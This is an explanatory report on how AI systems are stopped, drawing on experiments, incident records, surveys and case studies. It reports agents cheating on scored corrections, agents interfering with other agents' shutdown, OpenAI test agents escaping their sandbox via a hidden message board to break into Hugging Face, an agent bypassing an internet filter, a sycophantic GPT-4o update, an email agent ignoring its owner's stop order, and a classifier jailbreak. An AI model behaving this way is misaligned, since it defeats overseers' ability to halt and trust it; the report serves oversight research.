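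The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the correction achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a correction achieves 40%, 40% and 5% on three tests, the average is 28% but the geometric mean is 20%. If one test does not improve at all, the overall score is zero.

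For all ten failures, the best correction also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the gains were often far from complete. In two comparisons on giving in to a user's belief, the full system achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly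 due to luck. The experiment is better evidence that agents can try many possible corrections cheaply than that they have better ideas. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

To guard against side effects, the evaluator rejected any correction that clearly reduced the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This is sensible but narrow. The shop's repaired agent, which turned away honest customers who had no courier scan, could have passed because the check does not measure how an agent treats customers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. They also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive later training on other tasks.

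In a further, stricter trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model more aware of tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests. The best of more than 50 solutions scored 65% in a simulated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated, because Claude Sonnet 5 had worked to improve results in this kind of audit. For deployers setting their own release checks, the rejection rules are the most useful part of the trial to copy.

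A monitor and a second review identified 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. Most involved agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. Human engineers can do the same if a release gate lets them repeat a test until the new version passes, so the gate should count every attempt.

### Shutdown

Financial Express reports that a controlled September 2026 study of 17 models found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These percentages do not predict how often a deployed agent would resist being stopped.

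### What a laboratory leaves out

The volunteers in these experiments had no customers waiting, no manager who wanted the agent back in service and no bonus tied to its speed. Most supervised a system for an hour or two at most. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, with little connection to practice. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) finds that short laboratory studies are typical, with a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology among the exceptions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that real oversight continues over many sessions, which may bring out further problems.

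Some workplace conditions missing from the experiments could make reviewers better than the volunteers. A clerk who has handled refunds for ten years knows the products and the usual tricks, and can ask a colleague. Other conditions could make reviewers worse, such as months of correct decisions by the agent or a supervisor who complains about every delay. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, and cannot show whether a shift leader who is allowed to halt a profitable system would do so.

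A company can answer part of this by running its own experiments. The shop could plant a few claims with known errors among those its clerks check, block any payment on them, and count how many the clerks catch. It could also give randomly chosen clerks a shorter queue or a different display. If the clerks catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the shop would need several months of planted claims to compare two displays. Real emergencies are much too rare in one shop to study this way, and a rehearsed halt cannot reproduce the pressure to keep a profitable system running. Evidence on how people behave under that pressure has to come from organisations that have already had to decide whether to stop a system.

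## What incident records and surveys show

Most decisions about whether to stop an AI system happen out of public view. The public mainly learns about cases that went badly enough for someone to report them. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez analysed about 1,400 such incidents and found that in about four out of five, nothing stopped the system. Surveys provide some evidence about companies missing from these records.

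### How two language models coded the incidents

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit organisation compiles from public reports. Each entry is an alleged harm, or near harm, that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the version of May 2026, with 1,480 incidents since 2003, and set 80 of them aside to develop his questions. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 independently. For each incident they read a summary and up to eight reports, and answered three questions:

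1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped it?
3. Would a stop have been possible, and if the means were missing, were they technical or legal?

In 187 incidents the AI system turned out to be incidental, which left 1,213.

The models agreed on the second question in 80% of these incidents and on the third in 60%. Some agreement arises by chance, because two careless coders who nearly always answered "no stop" would often coincide. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

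kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. For the second question, chance would give about 63% agreement, so kappa is 0.46. For the third, it is only 0.32. The findings about what was missing are therefore less reliable than the finding that most systems kept running.

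Perez fixed the questions before the coding began and publicly registered his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole collection. This is good practice, but he registered the rules after both models had finished and after he had looked at their disagreements in 200 incidents. Registering them before the coding would have given more protection against rules that happen to suit the results.

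The main figure, that 80% of incidents had no stop, hardly depends on the disputed cases. When no other rule settled a disagreement about whether a stop had occurred, Perez assumed that one had, which works against his own argument. The opposite assumption raises the figure to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, it is 82.6%. But two models can make the same mistake, and when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed the coding in five.

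### Who stopped the systems

In the 241 incidents with a stop, an institution usually intervened.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

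Technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest. Their rarity is weak evidence against building them, because a cut-off that works in time often leaves no harm to report.

Stops are also hard to distinguish from late reactions. When a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving car tests after a car killed a pedestrian. How rare stops appear therefore depends on how strictly they are defined.

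Stops were more frequent when the system had more autonomy. They occurred in 17.6% of incidents with tools that do not act as agents, 22.9% of those with systems that assist a person's decision, and 31.7% of those with agents. For the same type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for an agent as for a tool. Perez does not settle whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because these machines are more dangerous. Permits may also contribute, since a regulator can suspend a robotaxi's licence to drive but has no similar power over most software. The percentages are approximate because the models' labels matched less often for a system's autonomy than for what had stopped it.

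Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject despite its operator's first attempts to correct it. But Perez's data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and agents make up only about a tenth of the cases.

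### What was missing when nothing stopped them

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the other 632, the means did not exist, because a legal or institutional power was missing in 506 and technology was missing in 126. The pattern depends heavily on the type of harm and the type of system.

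| | Legal or institutional means missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system** | | | |
| Tools | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist decisions | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez uses COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as an example of a legal gap. American courts kept using it for years after critics documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. The mall robot is an example of a technical gap, because it could not recognise the danger in time.

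The legal share is high partly because one of Perez's coding rules classifies deepfakes and similar AI-made content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 cases were classified as technical instead, because no filter can reliably catch such content beforehand, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. If they were left out, it would be 67%. The general claim that law matters more than technology is therefore much less secure than it looks. The same rule also accounts for part of the large contrast between physical and other harms, because most deepfake cases fall under the other harms.

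The figures for agents also provide little evidence about software such as the refund agent, because only six of the 30 technical gaps among agents involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

A more useful figure for deployers, calculated from Perez's data, is how often someone could have stopped the agent but did not. Nothing stopped the agent in 82 incidents. The means to stop it were missing in 35 of these and available but unused in the other 47, or 57%. The corresponding share for tools is only 26%. The two models' answers differed most on whether the means were missing or unused, and Perez's rules count many doubtful cases as unused. Even so, the result suggests that a company that can already switch off its agent should next set a trigger for doing so and give someone the authority and duty to act on it.

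### Why four in five is not a failure rate

Incident records tend to miss successful stops, and this alone could produce Perez's figure. Suppose companies stop half of all harmful systems in time. If one in ten of the unstopped cases reaches the database, but only one in forty of the stopped ones, then 80% of the entries will show no stop, as in Perez's analysis. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the true share of stops could be much higher than 20%.

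The cases are also unrepresentative, with a median date of 2024 and a bias towards public harms such as deepfakes. The database includes near harms, some of which someone may have averted by stopping the system, but it does not label them, so Perez could not analyse them separately.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues asked people who monitor AI systems what makes the work difficult. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, two small ones for federal staff and invited outsiders and a larger one with 157 participants. In total, about 200 outside experts took part. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks, together with passages from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these to the refund agent.

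| Kind of monitoring | Example for the refund agent | A difficulty that participants or papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of claims decided wrongly | Correct answers arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Outages and delays | Logs are scattered over several systems |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand a refusal | Most users ignore surveys, and the unhappy ones answer |
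| Security | Customers who try to trick the agent | A system may behave differently when it is monitored |
| Compliance | Whether refusals respect consumer law | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups get more refusals | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single report |

Participants focused more on human factors and less on security than the papers did. This may mean researchers have neglected problems that practitioners meet every day, such as users changing their behaviour once they get used to a system.

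Other difficulties affected every kind of monitoring. Participants found no agreed standards for methods and tools, and often did not know what to measure. Developers have little information about how customers use their models, and deployers have little information about the models themselves. Some employees ask AI services work questions through private accounts, which their employers cannot monitor. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can extend their checks. Monitoring also costs money and needs specialists who are hard to hire. A company that reports an incident may harm itself and gain nothing.

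Many of the open questions were about responsibility. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also asked who should monitor the systems, who should repair faults, how to combine automated and human checks, and how often to check. Anytime-valid tests make the last question easier to answer.

The workshops identified problems but did not measure how common they are. Rao and colleagues counted remarks and papers, not companies. The people they invited to the small workshops already knew the subject, so an ordinary deployer may have more basic difficulties, such as having no usable logs.

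### What developers document about stopping their agents

Deployers who want to know whether they can stop a product usually start with the supplier's documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It recorded 45 pieces of information for each agent, including details of its price and emergency stop. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

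The documentation for 20 of the 30 agents describes a way to pause or stop them. Four others can work autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. Some business platforms only let users stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop that runs its refund and stock-ordering agents on such a platform has to halt both to stop a few bad refunds, so a shift leader has good reason to hesitate.

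Information about monitoring was also limited. Twelve of the agents had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached their usage limit. Ten showed a detailed record of each action. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can follow individual runs.

The largest gaps were in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. The share was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself instead of the model inside it.

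An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or may show them to paying customers. The researchers read about the products but did not test them, so a documented stop button may not work under load. Some of the products have probably changed since December 2025. The index is most useful to buyers as a list of questions, starting with whether one agent can be stopped without stopping the others and whether the supplier has tried it.

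Nearly all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a buyer who wants a second agent as a fallback should check whose model it uses.

### How much work people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to human review when the amount of work to check grows quickly. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

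Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably does not explain all of the increase. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain associated with AI was 1.46-fold.

The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

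| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes made in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and to have handled the extra pull requests by simply approving them.

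He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. But these measures miss security incidents, code that is hard to maintain, and faults that nobody has noticed. Less careful review could delay the discovery of faults.

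The company was unusually well suited to the experiment because it placed no limits on employees' use of AI tools, and other firms may have more or fewer reviewers available. The results are still a warning about policies that require "human review" without defining it, because a reviewer can comply by approving a change without comment, and the company's records would show nothing wrong. A better record would include how often reviewers comment, how often they reject a change, and how long they take.

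How a growing caseload affects review depends on what the review is for. A shop that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 claims a day can keep measuring its error rate with the same 200 checks. But if clerks must approve each large refund before it is paid, the shop needs ten times as many approvals. It must then hire more clerks, raise the refund amount that requires approval, or accept that clerks will read less carefully.

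### What companies say about their own control

McKinsey's survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. How many of them can control those agents is harder to establish, because the companies that run surveys on this often sell products for controlling agents. Gravitee (2026), for example, publishes a report on the security of AI agents and sells a platform for managing them.

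In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, collected 418 survey responses from IT and security professionals. The survey found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about. Token Security, which sells software for discovering such agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, but the alliance's analysts evaluated the answers. Respondents can report an unknown agent only after someone has found it, so a company that never looks will report none. The 82% figure is therefore a good reason to search for unknown agents, but a poor basis for comparing companies.

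Another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. One would expect this if agents often work through employees' logins.

*Global CISO Insights 2026* reports that 26% of companies could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 5% could not identify or stop such an agent at all. CISO stands for chief information security officer, and the report's publisher, Okta, sells software that controls who can log in to what. Of the companies that Okta calls advanced, 50% could revoke access within minutes, while 18% of those it calls reactive could not identify or stop a rogue agent. Better management of agents' identities may well explain the difference, as Okta argues. But if Okta counted fast revocation as a sign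 of an advanced company, part of the difference follows from the definition.

The last two surveys are hard to reconcile, because 68% of organisations in one cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, yet only 5% in the other say they could not identify or stop a rogue agent. The surveys asked different people different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Respondents may also be too optimistic about an emergency they have never had. A company can check its own answer by revoking a test agent's access, without warning the staff who would have to help, and timing how long it takes for every service to reject the agent's requests.

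## Cases in which companies withdrew, rolled back or paused AI systems

Few companies publicly explain how they came to stop an automated system, and most of the accounts come from the company itself. A few are detailed enough to show what the first sign of trouble was, who noticed it, how long the company took to act, what it stopped, what it left running and why it felt able to start again. The oldest case involves ordinary trading software rather than AI, but it is useful because a regulator reconstructed the events.

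### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update cost it more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the SEC, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), and Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight's engineers had written new code for a trading programme the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code replaced a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the marker, or *flag*, that had switched the old function on. Over several days from 27 July, the engineers installed the new code on the router's eight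 servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which began trading and, without the counter, kept trading after orders were complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks.

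Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before that, when one of its systems began sending staff automatic emails at 8:01. The 97 emails named the router and an error in the old function, but the system's designers had not intended them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees noticed large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

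Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point the team tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers started the old function too, and the losses grew faster. Knight had never tested the earlier program with these new orders.

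Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even before finding the cause. The SEC concluded that the firm's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the router kept trading, so even a crude rule, such as disconnecting any router whose account exceeds its limit, would have prevented most of the loss.

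Knight could have adopted such a rule after an earlier mistake. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks generated price quotes from test data left over from an exercise. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. More than a year after the 2012 losses, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case. The settlement also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, controlled its routers and responded to incidents.

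### The flattering version of GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and published two accounts of it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In some conversations the model also encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. At the time, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

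OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to the company's excessive attention to short-term user feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

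According to the second account, OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of others, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and several were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

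The A/B test was almost bound to give the result it did, because it relied on ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much they used the model, and a flattering model tends to do well on all three. The same kind of approval had helped to cause the fault. The experts' opinion was less precise, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On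 Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

ChatGPT stayed available, so most users lost only the new version when OpenAI withdrew it, which probably made the decision easier. OpenAI also did well to make the fast, partial correction first instead of leaving users with the faulty version for another day and a half. But nearly everyone received the update within two days of the start of its release. If OpenAI had limited it to a few per cent of users for a week, the complaints would have come from a much smaller group.

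OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and announce small updates. These promises address the decision that went wrong, but they don't specify how much concern is enough to stop a release. Staff can turn a tester's vague objection into a measurement. If testers find a model too agreeable, for example, staff can give it a few hundred questions that each contain a mistake and count how often it accepts the mistake before and after the update.

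### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 because the US government left it little choice. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, relied partly on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the model's answer.

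Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, found a *jailbreak*, a way to get Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to administration officials on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that concern about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly contributed to the decision.

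The government and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. A government official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

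The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, although the directive did not require it to cut off American users. A company can limit a stop to certain users or activities only if it can already distinguish them from the rest. The shop with the refund agent would have the same problem if it had to stop refunds to one country but had never recorded where its customers lived.

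All of Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers whose software could switch to one of them might have lost little more than some quality. Those who had built an agent around Fable 5 alone had less than five hours' warning on a Friday evening.

People still disagree about whether the evidence justified the stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested the jailbreak on other models, many weaker ones, including one from a competitor, found the same software weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude,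 saying the government would not have intervened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

The government has not published the finding behind its action, so outsiders mostly have Anthropic's side of the argument. On that evidence, the jailbreak looks too minor to justify withdrawing the models from everyone. The criticism of Anthropic's response may still be fair, because the company had three days of experience with an unusually capable model, and a short voluntary pause might have harmed it much less than the stop that followed.

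The return took 19 days and happened in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

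*The Law of Stop* describes this as a structured reopening based on evidence. It is a good precedent for rules on restarting, which most laws lack. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's experts thought better of the original safeguards than the order to withdraw the models suggests.

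The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first two criteria. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The government has not committed to the scale, however, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

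### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion, reported it to the police, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

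OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several earlier signals the company had received that its agents were leaving their intended environment. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents on an improvised board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, recognised that agents were using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

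The agents' activity continued until it disabled an internal software server late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they closed the weaknesses they had found, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day, and on 11 July they began to break into Hugging Face's live systems.

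This restart was probably the most damaging decision in the sequence. The responders had closed the route they knew about, but they had not established that the agents could no longer get out, and they did not know why the agents were trying. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents' messages to one another mattered, or even that the board existed. People elsewhere in the company had seen the board in May and again in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing some of the signs and failing to act on others.

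On 17 July, OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about OpenAI's own data. Actions that were not part of the attack on Hugging Face and targeted OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that finally led to a halt, on 19 July. Responders began to stop the active runs about five and a half hours after that alert.

Neither company could have identified the source quickly on its own. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left with another company. When they warned Hugging Face, its staff had already replaced two of the passwords after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its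 investigation. Once the two companies compared records, they connected the incidents in less than a day.

OpenAI then needed another nine days to find and halt everything related to the model that had done most of the damage.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Active runs of the evaluation |
| 20 July | All new runs of it, most internet access from the research environment, and the message board |
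| By 23 July | Known work with the family of research models; OpenAI also locked away their weights |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic |

The last row shows why a stop procedure needs an inventory. Despite its resources, OpenAI overlooked a running copy for six days after reporting that the whole family was shut down. Its customer products were not involved and stayed online throughout. The cyber evaluation remained off, and no other cyber evaluation could resume automatically, even if it carried less risk. OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work whether it may restart, and with what monitoring and limits on network access.

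Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide an outside view from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reported that, apart from exceptions they marked, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they studied the agents' behaviour, not the company's response. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. That period leaves out the alert of 27 June, the first repair and the eventual halt. No outsider has published a comparable check of the decisions that mattered most for stopping the agents.

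OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but a monitor that engineers improve after an incident can be expected to detect that incident. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the agents continue.

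The new rules for responding to alerts are therefore more important. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. Teams then have 30 minutes to verify the alert, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show in that time that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real but judged it harmless. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the system had classed the alert as serious. OpenAI had not yet defined the severity levels when it published the report.

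### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused or delayed work several more times that summer and autumn. It paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet access filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

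The September decision was much broader than the one on 5 July, when OpenAI repaired a single server and carried on. OpenAI would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, which leaves the company to judge itself, and an outsider could not tell whether it had met that condition. A better condition would be a specific test, such as agents trying and failing to get out of the new environment for a set number of days.

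Also in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The company's own tests found the problem before any customer depended on the model. Stopping is easiest at this point, because nobody needs a fallback and nothing has to be undone.

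Anthropic had a similar problem with its own evaluations. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed the oldest intrusion about three months after it happened, and the delay was again mostly in discovering the problem. The November postponement of its next model did not follow such an incident.

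### The email agent that ignored its owner

The smallest case involved Summer Yue's email agent. She noticed its deletions herself and told it to stop, but it continued until she ended its program at her computer. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive, a secondary source, she first wrote "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent received her messages as more text to interpret, like the rest of the conversation. Ending the program did not depend on the agent's interpretation, but she could not do it from her phone. Halting the agent therefore took as long as she needed to reach her desk. With preparation, she could have revoked the agent's access to her email account from any device.

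### How the cases compare

The times in the table run from the earliest recorded signal to a stop that lasted.

| Case | Who had the earliest signal | Time to a lasting stop | What guided the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Staff who received automatic emails | About 2¼ hours, including 45 minutes of trading | Improvisation |
| GPT-4o | Expert testers, before release | About five days from the start of the release | A release process without a rule for testers' doubts; then management's judgement |
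| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Researchers at Amazon | About a day from Amazon's first call; under five hours from the directive | A government order under export-control powers |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | An internal team, around 26 May | 54 days, or 22 from the alert of 27 June | Judgement of the staff on call |
| Email agent | Its owner | Probably minutes | Improvisation |

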